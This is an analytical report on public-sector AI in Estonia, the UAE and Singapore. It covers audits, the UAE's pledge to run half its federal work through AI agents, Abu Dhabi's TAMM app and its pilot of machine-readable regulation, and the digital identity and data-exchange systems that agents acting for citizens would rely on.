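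That last condition may no longer hold for everyone. The fund is now piloting a successor, OTT2, which updates its forecast when a client finishes a course or misses an appointment. In the pilot, which was due to start in April 2026, the roughly 20% of new jobseekers with the lowest risk no longer have to attend counselling, according to the OECD's *OTT2* (2026). If no counsellor reviews those cases, the forecast alone determines who gets an appointment. The chancellor wrote her letter before this change, and she had warned that automated decisions would bring further legal duties under the EU's AI Act.

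The case for the pilot depends on the model's accuracy, which the OECD entry lists as over 95% for OTT and an expected 98% for OTT2 but does not define. If accuracy means the share of people whose result the model predicts correctly, 95% would be remarkable, since finding a job also depends on employers and luck. The entry also puts the saving from shortening unemployment by one day at 3.8% of annual spending, which is harder to believe. That figure would make sense if people were typically out of work for less than a month.

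The fund's experience with its own staff is more convincing, partly because it is less flattering. The developers designed the first OTT without involving counsellors, many of whom did not trust it. New counsellors used it more than experienced ones, so counting the agencies that have a tool can miss large differences in how much people use it, even within one small organisation. For OTT2, the fund interviewed counsellors from the start.

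### Estonia beside eleven other countries

The Estonian audit was one of twelve that national audit offices carried out between May 2024 and December 2025 to examine their governments' readiness for AI, using a shared set of more than 92 questions on nine topics. The other countries were Albania, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) reports that Estonian authorities were at a "fairly similar level" to the rest, and that AI in all these public sectors was at a rather early stage and had not yet brought significant benefits.

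This weakens the idea that Estonia shows larger countries their own future. France, Italy and Poland each have more than 25 times as many people, and on this evidence they were not far behind. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint report from EUROSAI, the European organisation of audit offices, describes problems that closely match Estonia's. Every country was short of AI experts, fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget, and many reported higher productivity without consistent ways to measure it.

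However, this comparison is loose. The joint report's summary does not rank the countries, so "fairly similar" is the Estonian office's own reading. Audit offices had different powers and definitions, and some could not get answers to every question. Their subjects also differed. Estonia contributed a survey of agencies, while the French reports in the appendix cover national strategies for AI and AI research. The first findings came in at the end of 2024 and the last in October 2025, a long gap in this field. Germany, Britain and the Nordic countries did not take part, so Estonia may still be behind or ahead of the governments that people most often compare it with.

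Estonia does better in rankings of digital government, scoring 0.83 in the OECD's 2025 index against an average of 0.70. But the OECD says this index measures foundations such as strategies and standards, not how far particular services are digital. The two results are compatible if Estonia has unusually good foundations but had built only an ordinary amount of AI on them by the end of 2024.

### The robot judge that nobody was building

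Estonia's reputation has also led journalists to credit it with AI that did not exist. In March 2019, *Wired* reported that the justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge". The software would decide claims of less than €7,000, and the parties could appeal to a human. Other articles soon repeated the story, including Tangermann's *Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog* and Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*. Both relied on *Wired* and added no evidence.

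In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the report of an AI judge, by then almost three years old, misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project or even the ambition. The ministry did want to automate payment orders, a simple procedure for claiming debts. One department handles these orders, which make up about half of all civil cases. The ministry was also using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove names from published decisions. It did not explain how the misunderstanding arose, but the story may have come from the payment orders, since the ministry thought that procedure could one day run autonomously.

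### Eesti.ai and Aruait

In January 2026 the government and leading business people launched Eesti.ai, a national programme to speed up the use of AI. Gołębiowska (2026) reports in *Eesti.ai* that the programme aims to double labour productivity by 2035 and raise economic output by 50% within ten years, but she questions whether these effects are feasible. The programme's advisory board approved 15 projects in April.

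By June most of the projects were still in analysis, consultation or tendering, according to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026). The most advanced was a training scheme, which had held 35 workshops for about 1,200 people. Its target is 100,000 people, or about one resident in fourteen. The public-sector work had no leader until October, when Luukas Ilves took charge, according to Деловые ведомости's *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026).

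The training scheme soon ran into a dispute inside the government. In October the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister, sought a company to build and run a €10 million training platform. Its home page must handle 400,000 visitors at once, more than a quarter of the population, according to Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Education ministry challenges plan for new AI training portal* (2026) reported that a week later the education ministry asked why the state could not extend one of its existing learning portals. The auditors had warned about duplicate systems the year before. A small government can evidently still have trouble coordinating, although another ministry noticed this overlap before anyone had built the platform.

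Eesti.ai's boldest proposal is to give AI agents their own digital identities. A person could then allow an agent to look at data or prepare a payment up to a set limit, without giving it full access. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said in June that Estonia would be the first country to do this. ComplexDiscovery noted that he gave no starting date and did not explain who would be responsible for an agent's mistakes.

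A related project, Aruait, deals with the government's side of the exchange. If the parent applying for a childcare subsidy uses an agent, the agency has to establish whom the agent represents, whether it may read the family's income record and whether it may also submit the application. Permission for one step should not imply permission for the next, and the parent may still have to sign in person. Aruait's staff are working out how an agency can check all this, record what the agent did and stop it if the parent withdraws consent.

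The Information System Authority is running Aruait from May 2026 to April 2028 on a budget of €1 million. By late October 2026, it had held a launch event but had not confirmed a date for consulting suppliers, according to its *Reason Reserve / Aruait*. The team plans to test one complete service process and write guidance and requirements for others. If agencies wait for those rules, Estonians are unlikely to routinely use AI agents to deal with the state before 2028.

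## What has the UAE done towards running half its government with AI agents?

The UAE has promised to move half of its federal government to AI agents by April 2028, the same month Estonia's Aruait project is due to finish. By early December 2026, a little over seven months into the two years, the federal government had launched four agents for its own staff and an AI adviser for the Cabinet. It had also approved a strategy and a shared platform, but had not published its progress towards the 50%. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, is further along, with an app that can automatically renew a resident's licence or pay a bill. However, Abu Dhabi's own government runs that app, so its success would not fulfil the federal pledge.

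### What would count as half?

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, announced the pledge on 23 April 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government aims to transform 50% of its "sectors, services, and operations" by redesigning procedures around agents that carry out tasks and make decisions themselves. A taskforce under Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, is in charge of the work, which will proceed in phases across ministries.

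Sectors, services and operations are different units. A sector might be health or transport, a service might be renewing a permit, and an operation could be internal work such as paying a supplier. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that federal bodies completed more than 308 million transactions in a year through 1,633 digital services. Half would be about 817 services or more than 154 million transactions. If a few popular services account for most transactions, ministries could reach half of all transactions without changing hundreds of services. Neither figure covers internal operations, for which there appears to be no public total.

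It is also unclear what an agent has to do for a service to count, and the wording has softened. In April, Sheikh Mohammed spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making". The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November refers to models "supported by Agentic AI", according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An agent that finds information for an official answering a phone call would probably meet November's wording but not April's. The government could therefore report 50% while its staff still made most decisions.

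Ministers will have a large say in how their own progress is measured. Under a framework from May, each minister heads a team that sets the ministry's targets and chooses its indicators. The prime minister has said he will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new standards, which gives them a reason to choose indicators that are easy to meet. The federal government also has an automated performance system, which tracks over 150 million data points a month, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*. That system could collect the ministries' figures, but this would not make the figures independent.

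To check the claim, an outsider would need a list of all federal services and operations, a description of what the agent does in each, and the share of cases it completes without staff. The government does not appear to have published such a list, and there does not seem to be a public audit like the one in Estonia.

### From the pledge to a shared platform

Much of the planning came after the pledge. On 12 May, Al Gergawi told the prime minister that his team had begun identifying the requirements and mechanisms for reaching 50%, according to the Dubai Protocol Department's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). Six days later, the Cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* named these four categories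 but not the services in them. "Residents' services" could mean anything from a minor change of address to a residence permit, which most people in the country depend on.

The Cabinet also approved AI agent training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Universities and technology companies helped design the programme, which has separate tracks for leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and future trainers. Estonia's training target for public employees is much smaller, even adjusted for population. But the UAE's figure is also a target, and the federal government does not appear to have reported how many people have finished the training.

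The first federal agents arrived on 20 May, at a retreat for more than 400 ministers, officials and media representatives. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes four:

- a procurement agent that helps purchasing teams find suppliers;
- a tax auditing agent that verifies data and supports reviews;
- a "customer happiness" agent that finds information for staff who deal with the public;
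- a technical support agent that manages IT services and helps fix faults.

All four mainly assist officials, so the UAE, like Singapore, began with tools for its own staff. The government called this a launch but did not say how many people used the agents or how many cases the agents handled. The most detailed figures at the retreat came from ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, which had over 115 agents in functions such as finance and personnel. Its experience may help the government with procurement or IT but offers little guidance on deciding who qualifies for a benefit.

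By August, more than 50 federal bodies had taken part in workshops, according to The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026). But in September most of the work was still preparation. *Cybersecurity, oversight and skills key as UAE advances AI ambitions, say experts* (Alzaabi, 2026) describes a first phase of building skills, assessing services and setting priorities, after which selected projects would be implemented.

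On 2 September, the Cabinet approved the "launch and use" of an AI system for its own work. The system's AI adviser has 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies, laws and strategies, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. It also follows up on ministers' decisions. Ministers keep the power to decide, but the adviser could still influence them by leaving things out. For example, if its analysis of a draft law misses a cost to small businesses, ministers may approve the law without discussing that cost. The system is more than a plan, but there is no public evidence of how often ministers consult it or whether its advice is good.

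On 25 November the Cabinet approved the strategy together with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can develop and run agents. FedAI has a single secure point of access, the National AI Gateway, and lets ministries share what they build. A ministry with a good agent for checking invoices could offer it to the others, much as GovTech's catalogue lets Singapore's agencies reuse central products. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government named its first 17 partners two days later, a mix of national and international AI companies. These steps are necessary, but they don't show that ministries are running agents on FedAI.

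Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that the UAE already had most of the computing power it needed and that the hardest part would be redesigning workflows, policies and processes. For instance, if three ministries each have to approve the same document, an agent can pass it between them faster, but removing two of the approvals requires a change to the rules.

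### Mira and the federal targets

The government has announced Mira, a "concierge" agent for federal services, but has not yet launched it. The government says that everyone who uses its services will have access from March 2027 and will be able to ask for what they need in their own language. The Cabinet has told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira by set dates. Singapore's Chat.Gov.SG explains schemes, but Mira will also have to identify users, presumably through the UAE Pass digital identity, and get several ministries' systems to work together. Mira could launch with a few connected services or several hundred, so the number of services will be more informative than the launch date.

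The November strategy attaches numbers to the wider project. Some are much easier to check than others:

| Target | What a check would require |
|---|---|
| Agents support 50% of operations, services and procedures | A full list of all three, and a minimum that an agent must do |
| 80,000 employees trained | Training records, plus later evidence that people use the skills |
| At least 90% of agent systems on secure government infrastructure | An inventory of agents and where each one runs |
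| At least 50% less time for operations and for developing strategies | Times for the same work before and after |
| 90% better quality and accuracy of government outputs | A definition of quality and a starting figure |

Training is the easiest target to measure, and the infrastructure target is also measurable if ministries report all their agents. Whether the government meets the time target depends on whose time it measures. An agent might halve the time an official spends on a permit while the applicant still waits three weeks for an inspection.

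The quality target makes little sense as it stands, because a ministry that already gets 95% of its decisions right cannot raise that figure by 90%. It might instead mean cutting errors by 90%, which would take the ministry from 95% to 99.5%. That standard would be very demanding, and proving that the ministry had met it would require someone to recheck thousands of decisions.

### Abu Dhabi's app and Dubai's accelerator

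The best-known examples of AI in UAE public services come from Abu Dhabi's own government. Its TAMM app, whose name means "consider it done", combines services that were once spread across some 80 websites and apps. In *TAMM & AI in Government*, an interview by Yovchev (2026), Wesam Lootah, a senior official in Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, said that as of October 2026 TAMM offered more than 1,170 services to over 4.5 million users and processed more than 17 million transactions a year.

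Lootah also said that 96% of those transactions were completed "autonomously", which sounds as if Abu Dhabi has already met the 50% pledge. He did not define the word, and the figure probably includes a lot of ordinary software, since a task like paying a parking fine online requires no official and no AI.

AutoGov, a feature that Abu Dhabi added to TAMM in October 2025, is closer to an AI agent. A resident gives consent and sets preferences once. When a vehicle registration is about to expire, AutoGov checks that the resident is still eligible and deals with the agencies involved. It can also pay bills and book routine health appointments. AutoGov is in use and does more for residents than anything comparable in Singapore or Estonia. However, Abu Dhabi does not appear to have published how many people have switched it on or how often it makes mistakes.

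TAMM also uses AI for simpler tasks, such as working out which agency should fix a broken streetlight from a resident's photograph. The agency cannot close the request until the resident confirms the repair, as the app's director general, Mohamed Al Askar, explained in Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026). This is a sensible check because it stops an agency from improving its figures by closing unfinished jobs. The federal strategy would benefit from a similar check.

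Lootah counted more than 100 AI applications in use at more than 40 Abu Dhabi government bodies, and another 200 in development. About 10,000 doctors use AI to review patient information, and software monitors footage from 625 road cameras for hazards. These are an official's own figures, like many of those from Singapore, and they do not measure how well the systems perform.

Foreign coverage has added less evidence than its volume suggests. Axios reported near-universal adoption of TAMM after two long interviews with Al Askar. The Next Web then drew on the Axios report for an article with a much bolder headline, *Abu Dhabi already runs its government on AI*. Reports of Estonia's robot judge spread in a similar way, though the robot judge, unlike TAMM, did not exist.

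Rashid (2026), in the Fortune article *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, wrote that it was too early to know how much money or how many hospital visits Abu Dhabi's health AI would save. He also found it unclear whether patients could refuse AI analysis of their records while still letting their doctors use the records.

The $3.5 billion (AED 13 billion) in the article's title is Abu Dhabi's budget for digital government from 2025 to 2027, so it covers much more than AI. That is roughly $300 a year for each of the emirate's 4 million or so residents, compared with about €180 per resident for all public-sector IT in Estonia. Abu Dhabi therefore budgets more per resident, but the difference is smaller than the headline figure suggests, unless the emirate funds ordinary IT separately.

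Dubai separately started an accelerator in October 2026 to help 33 government entities develop AI agents. That figure is the number of participants, not of working agents, and it doesn't belong in the federal count.

### How can software check a food import?

Abu Dhabi and OpenAI launched Machine-Readable Government on 2 November 2026. The project turns selected regulations into a form that software can apply, so that officials can check routine applications faster. The first pilot is with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority and covers food imports. The official text, carried in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), describes the pilot as "already in production", which suggests it handles real applications, but it is still one pilot. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native'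 Government* (2026) notes that nobody has announced how many services will follow.

An existing rule can illustrate the idea. The food authority keeps a "Golden List" of products with a strong safety record, which go through simplified import procedures so that inspectors can concentrate on riskier food, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. It is unclear whether the pilot includes this rule, and Abu Dhabi has not published the technical design. But a check on the rule would probably work roughly like this:

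1. Officials split the written rule into clauses and give each one a reference number. One clause might state that a listed product qualifies for simplified clearance.
2. They turn the clause into a question with a definite answer: is this product on the list?
3. The software reads the importer's documents, identifies the product and compares it with the list.
4. It reports that the shipment qualifies, does not qualify or needs a closer look, and links the result to the clause.
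5. An official reads the result, opens the clause if necessary and decides.

A language model helps most with the third step. An importer might write "marinated chicken pieces, chilled" when the list contains only "chilled chicken". Conventional software would struggle to match the two, while a model can recognise that they are similar. But whether marinated chicken should count as chilled chicken is a food safety question, and the model could easily answer it confidently without an official noticing that the question had come up.

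Linking each result to a clause makes such mistakes easier to find, because the official can compare the result with the rule. It also gives a rejected importer something specific to dispute. However, the link shows only which rule the software applied, and the software may still have misread the documents. If the developers forgot to include a clause, there will be no result or link for it. The authority could look for both kinds of error by running old applications through the system and comparing the results with the inspectors' decisions.

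CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) gives the clearest public account of who makes decisions. Officials remain responsible for final decisions and handle complex cases themselves. The system is not meant to decide on its own in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect someone's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. Food imports seem a reasonable place to start under these limits, although a contaminated shipment could harm many people besides the applicant.

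CairoScene also reports that approvals which used to take days could take minutes, at any hour. It is hard to see how an official could decide every case under those conditions, unless officials work through the night or approve results in large batches. An official approving large batches would probably read very little of each result. Abu Dhabi could show that human control is real by publishing how often officials overrule the software, but it does not appear to have done so. Independent press accounts do not provide this evidence either. For example, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the details to the government's own statement.

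Officials could also use rules in this form to search for conflicts between two departments' requirements, or apply a draft rule to last year's shipments to see how many would fail. Abu Dhabi plans to extend the project to construction permits, business licences and procurement, and to connect it to TAMM. The federal government has a separate and much broader idea, a "regulatory digital twin" that would contain all UAE legislation and case law in machine-readable form. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, traces this idea to a federal white paper from January 2026. Abu Dhabi's pilot does not show that the federal system would work.

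OpenAI's models process the applications in data centres inside the UAE. Abu Dhabi owns the resulting data, and OpenAI does not train models on it. However, Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that functions such as logging in and routing requests may still run abroad, and that the enterprise service supported only one model, GPT-5.2. If the same terms apply to the government, keeping data in the country could mean doing without OpenAI's newer models. Singapore's disconnected servers involve a similar compromise.

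### Should the deadline come first?

Officials argue that governments that adopt AI agents early will lead and the rest will fall behind. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the federal minister for AI, told the May retreat that slower governments risked a widening gap in capability. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, wrote that adopting agents across government turns AI from a specialist's tool into a core skill. The officials' argument is weaker than it sounds, because a government that waits two years can buy better models and learn from others' mistakes. The newspaper's argument is more persuasive, because staff learn to work with agents largely by using them.

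A better argument for the deadline is that it settles disputes between departments. Ruba Al Hassan, a senior Abu Dhabi official, told Fortune's Rashid that visiting delegations often ask how the emirate got its departments to cooperate. She described meetings of eight government groups that agree on the goal before discussions start. The federal government's pledge may have had a similar effect. It approved FedAI in about seven months, while Estonia's plan for shared AI infrastructure slipped. But a fixed date also gives officials less reason to report that a service is unsuitable for an agent.

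Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian digital minister, criticised the plan in the Taipei Times (2026), calling it "reckless" and speed of adoption "a vendor's metric". They fear that agents will repeat mistakes across thousands of cases, that nobody will be able to reconstruct a decision made in many steps, and that people will have to prove their innocence to a machine. Their examples include the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused about 35,000 families of fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for supposed debts.

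Neither scheme used AI agents, so the examples are better evidence about automation without proper appeals than about the technology the UAE is adopting. The critics also exaggerate when they describe a government that runs without human intervention. The Week reported in August that officials would still make consequential decisions, and the first four federal agents all assist staff. Business Today's *World's first AI-run government* (2026) lists quality of implementation and the ability to redesign work around AI as measures of success alongside speed of adoption.

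Still, the critics are probably right about the incentive. A minister can show how many services have an agent by a certain date, but judging the quality of decisions takes longer and may produce embarrassing results. Aben Pagar, a risk consultant, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* that Gulf governments' AI rules are often clear as strategy but still maturing in daily operation. He recommends that each system have a named owner and that people be able to challenge its decisions. There is little public evidence so far on whether the federal agents meet this standard. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, classes the plan as a potential hazard and records no harm, but it dates from the day of the announcement.

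Participants in a private roundtable held by the think tank ORF Middle East suggested a more cautious order. They wanted laws, independent certification and clear responsibility for errors in place before large-scale use. They would begin with frequent, reversible tasks such as licence renewals and parking, and keep strong human oversight and appeals in areas such as immigration, welfare and tax. AutoGov fits that advice well, but the federal tax auditing agent fits it only if auditors check its findings before acting on them and taxpayers can appeal to a person.

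In healthcare, the federal government is writing the law while it plans the rollout. In May, the Cabinet approved the first list of services for agents and, at the same meeting, ordered a federal law on medical AI, which is to cover safety standards, legal liability and patients' rights.

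## How do digital identity and data exchange support government AI?

An AI agent that deals with the state on someone's behalf has to show whom it represents, obtain records from other agencies and produce a signature with legal force. A language model cannot supply these functions, so the agent needs other systems that do. Estonia, Singapore and the UAE built such systems long before they had agents, which helps explain why they can try agents early. But they built them for people, and a login that proves a person's identity does not show whether that person or their software is using it. None of the three countries had fully solved this problem by early December 2026.

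### One application, step by step

Suppose the parent applying for a childcare subsidy asks an agent to handle the application. The agent can read the rules and draft the answers by itself, but at six points it depends on other systems:

| Step | What the agent relies on | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | A digital identity that ties the parent to one official record | The agency cannot tell her from someone who knows her name and birthday, so she has to visit an office |
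| Obtain authority | A record of what the agent may do for her, and until when | The agent uses her login and can do everything she can |
| Fetch records | A data exchange layer between agencies | She photographs payslips and birth certificates, and the agent has to interpret them |
| File | A form that accepts applications from software | The agent clicks through web pages and may fail when the layout changes |
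| Sign | A digital signature that the law recognises | She prints, signs and posts a form |
| Log | A record of each action that nobody can quietly alter | Nobody can establish later whether she, the agent or an official made a mistake |

Missing records are a particular problem for AI, and good data exchange leaves less of the work to it. If the tax authority supplies the parent's income as a number, the model has very little to misread. If the model has to find the income on a photographed payslip, it may confuse pay before tax with pay after tax, and the finished form will look just as convincing.

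Singapore ran a trial with Google, starting in August 2025 and lasting about four months, in which an agent guided applicants and social workers through applications for social assistance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) reports that such an agent could reduce the need for helplines and follow-up on incomplete forms. The agents in the trial worked from screenshots, and the agency suggested adding other methods for pages dense with information. It also found that logins and permissions may have to change, because most digital systems today are designed for human users.

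### Estonia's ID card and X-Road

Estonia has issued identity cards with a chip since 2002, and citizens must hold one from the age of 15. The chip contains two secret keys, each with its own PIN. When a cardholder logs in to a website, the site sends a new random number. The cardholder enters the first PIN, and the chip signs the number with the first key, which never leaves the chip. The website then checks the signature against the cardholder's public certificate. The second key produces signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. People can also log in and sign with Mobiil-ID, which uses a phone's SIM card, or with an app called Smart-ID.

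Estonians log in this way nearly 500 million times a year, or about once per resident per day, and give more than 100 million digital signatures, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026). Luukas Ilves, who has since taken charge of Estonia's public-sector AI work, considers the personal code behind the card even more important. Every state register, bank and pharmacy files a person's records under the same eleven digits. The code appears on invoices and class lists, but knowing it does not let anyone log in.

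X-Road then lets the registers exchange data. If the benefits agency needs the parent's income, its software sends a query to the agency's gateway, called a security server. The gateway signs the query with the agency's key, encrypts it and sends it directly to the tax board's gateway, which checks that the query comes from a registered member and that the tax board has given this agency access to income data, since membership alone does not grant access. The answer comes back by the same route, also signed. Both gateways normally keep a copy, and a time-stamping service certifies that the copies existed at a particular time.

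The agencies keep these records themselves rather than in one central database. X-Road's central server keeps a list of members and the security rules. *Resisting Failure*, from NIIS, the Nordic institute that develops X-Road, explains that if one gateway fails, only the services on it stop. The central server is a more serious weak point, but the gateways can keep working without it for a limited period.

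An important limit of this design for AI is that X-Road would carry a query from an AI agent exactly as it carries one from an official. X-Road (2019), the project's security specification, describes checks on organisations, not on the people using their systems. The benefits agency has to identify its own user, and the tax board largely relies on it to do so properly. The agency can include the user's identity in the query, but the logs will not show whether an AI agent or an official sent it unless the agency chooses to record that.

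The logs also depend on each agency's settings. An administrator can switch off the logging of message contents. By default, the software clears archived messages from its database after 30 days, though a dispute over a subsidy could easily begin later. The administrator has to move the archive files into long-term storage.

Estonia's data tracker lets residents see which officials have looked at their data, but it covers only 22 databases and agencies join it voluntarily, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, said the tracker had helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. In November 2026 the government approved a bill that would extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the security service, but parliament has not yet passed it. Even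 under the bill, people under surveillance would find out only after the proceedings had ended.

Estonia's scores in the OECD's digital government index suggest that its digital foundations are strong but unfinished. It scores 0.93 for its use of data, against an average of 0.74, but a slightly below-average 0.71 for building digital technology into the design of public-sector processes. An agency can receive a parent's income data in seconds and still require the parent to follow a procedure designed for paper.

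### Singpass, Myinfo and UAE Pass

GovTech runs Singpass, Singapore's digital identity system, which dates from 2003. Users approve a login in an app with their face, a fingerprint or a passcode, and can sign documents the same way. About 97% of citizens and permanent residents aged 15 or over have an account. Many banks and other companies also accept Singpass.

Myinfo, a companion service, fills in forms with data the government already holds. The parent would log in, see that the form requires her address, income and children's birth records, and agree to share them. Myinfo would then fill in most of the form with data from the responsible agencies.

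In March 2026 Lau told Parliament that some Singaporean forms still require citizens to enter information the government already has. Lau (2026), in *Opening Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau*, credited a 2018 act with helping agencies share data so that citizens would not have to repeat themselves, and introduced amendments to the act. A legal basis and a good platform are evidently not enough, because each agency must also rebuild its own forms and databases.

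UAE Pass also has to work across a federation. The federal digital regulator launched it in 2018 with the digital authorities of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. It builds on the Emirates ID, a card that citizens and residents must hold. To open a full account, a user scans their face, and the system compares the scan with the federal identity record. The same login works for federal ministries, Dubai's services and Abu Dhabi's TAMM app. Users can also sign documents and share official ones, such as a residence permit.

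The three systems differ in how much they centralise, how easily residents can avoid them and what residents can check afterwards:

| | Where the data are | Can residents avoid it? | Who can see the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | With each agency; X-Road carries queries directly between them | The card is compulsory, but using it online is not; there are two main alternatives for logging in | Agencies keep the X-Road logs; residents can check access to 22 databases |
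| Singapore | With agencies, but GovTech runs the login and shared channels for data | Legally yes, though avoiding it means relying on counters and helpers | Residents can see their own logins and Myinfo consents, but generally not officials' searches |
| UAE | A federal identity record, with service records at federal and emirate bodies | Rarely, because many services accept no other login | There appears to be no public counterpart to Estonia's tracker |

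Estonia's arrangement makes it harder for one intruder or government office to collect everything, while Singapore's makes it easier to improve many services at once. The difference is limited, though, because all three countries file people's records under a single national number and let one credential open most services. A thief who steals someone's credential can log in to one agency after another, even without a central database.

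### When the card and the number failed

In late August 2017, researchers led by a Czech university team warned Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, about a flaw in the chips of roughly 750,000 ID cards. The chips, made by the German company Infineon, had generated keys with a hidden pattern. An attacker could use the pattern to calculate the secret half of a key from its public half, then log in or sign as the card's owner without the card or its PINs. The researchers estimated that each key would cost tens of thousands of dollars to break, which made mass theft unlikely but an attack on a minister or a rich businessman conceivable. Estonia found no case of misuse.

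The government told the public about the flaw on 5 September and closed the online directory of public certificates, which could have helped an attacker. Its engineers prepared an update that replaced the faulty keys with a different type, and owners could install it from home or at a police office. On the night of 3 November, the government blocked online use of affected cards that still had the old keys. By the end of March 2018, owners had updated almost 500,000 cards. Mobiil-ID users did not need the update because the flaw did not affect their SIM cards.

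A single supplier's mistake had affected more than half the population at once. Infineon had known about the flaw since February, and for half a year even a very capable government kept relying on the weak cards. Estonia coped well because it could replace the keys remotely and many people had a second way to log in. AI agents would make that second login method more important. If agents had been handling most benefit applications in November 2017, blocking the cards would have stopped the agents too, and the agency would have needed enough staff to take over.

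Singapore's failure in December 2024 took no technical skill to exploit. On 9 December, the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority, which keeps the business register, launched a new website whose free search for people displayed full national identity numbers, known as NRIC numbers. The authority disabled the search on 13 December, after a public outcry. By then it had received more than 500,000 queries from about 28,000 internet addresses, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 queries on a normal day. The number of queries does not show how many people's numbers strangers saw.

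Singapore's business registry showed full national identity (NRIC) numbers in its search because of a misunderstanding between the registry and the digital ministry, despite the government's reputation for coordination. In July 2024 the ministry had told agencies to stop using partly hidden NRIC numbers, because people could often work out the missing digits and hiding them gave a false sense of security. The registry took this to mean that it should show the numbers in full. An official review later criticised both the ministry's unclear instructions and the registry's handling of them. The registry restored the search without any NRIC numbers.

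The exposure mattered more because some private companies treated the NRIC number as a secret, using it as a default password or as proof that a caller was the customer. Singpass was intact, and a thief could not log in to it with the number alone. The longer-term remedy has been to stop companies from using the number this way. The Online Citizen's *Jasmin Lau* (2026) reports that agencies are moving away from partial numbers and using full ones only where they need accurate identification. From 1 January 2027, more than two years after the exposure, private organisations that misuse the numbers risk breaching data protection law.

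Estonia could replace its faulty keys within months, but Singapore could hardly give everyone a new number. A parliamentary question recorded in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *SEPARATE UNIQUE IDENTIFIER FOR SINGAPORE RESIDENTS* (2025) raised the possibility of a separate identifier that could be changed after a leak. This would help for a while, but people would have to give the new identifier to many organisations, so it would gradually become as widely known as the old one. It seems sounder to treat the number as public and rely for security on keys that the state can replace, which is close to what Estonia already does.

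### Who is the agent, and who is responsible for it?

An agent that uses the parent's login is indistinguishable from the parent, so the logs would attribute everything it does to her. The Next Web's *Estonia wants to give every AI agent its own ID number* (2026) explains that agents usually have to log in as their user, with access to everything the user can see. In Estonia, an agent with the parent's card and first PIN could read her health records as well as her income. With the second PIN, it could also sign a loan agreement.

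States already have a better arrangement for human helpers. In Ilves's example, an accountant who files a company's taxes logs in as herself, with rights the company has granted, so the tax board's system can distinguish her from the owner and check when her authority ends. The Estonian tax and customs portal alone offers more than 191 separate permissions. A bookkeeping program that does the same work under the owner's login has no such limits.

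In a parliamentary debate on the subject on 4 November 2026, Lau said that people need to know who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for its actions, AsiaOne reported. These are three separate gaps. An agency might recognise a parent's agent without knowing what she had allowed it to do, or have her clear permission without knowing whether the program presenting it is the one she chose. And if the agent claims money for a child she does not have, someone must repay it, whether the parent or the company that supplied the agent.

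According to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), Tin Pei Ling, the member of parliament who called for the debate, argued that AI agents can no longer be treated as machines that humans operate. She proposed a national registry where others could verify an agent's identity and mandate. Lau supported the aim but did not commit to a registry, saying the government would first work with industry on emerging standards and then assess whether Singapore needed one. GovTech's own registry will cover only the agents that public agencies use.

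Singapore's central bank is working with financial institutions and AI companies to develop a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keeps a record for auditors. This comes closest to what the childcare example requires, because it checks the agent's authority when the agent acts. IMDA is exploring with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether the internet's domain name system could help verify agents. That system translates names such as gov.sg into network addresses, and only the holder of a name can change its entries, so a company could use an entry to vouch for its agents on any platform. But this would only confirm which company was behind an agent, and the benefits agency would still need to know what the parent had authorised.

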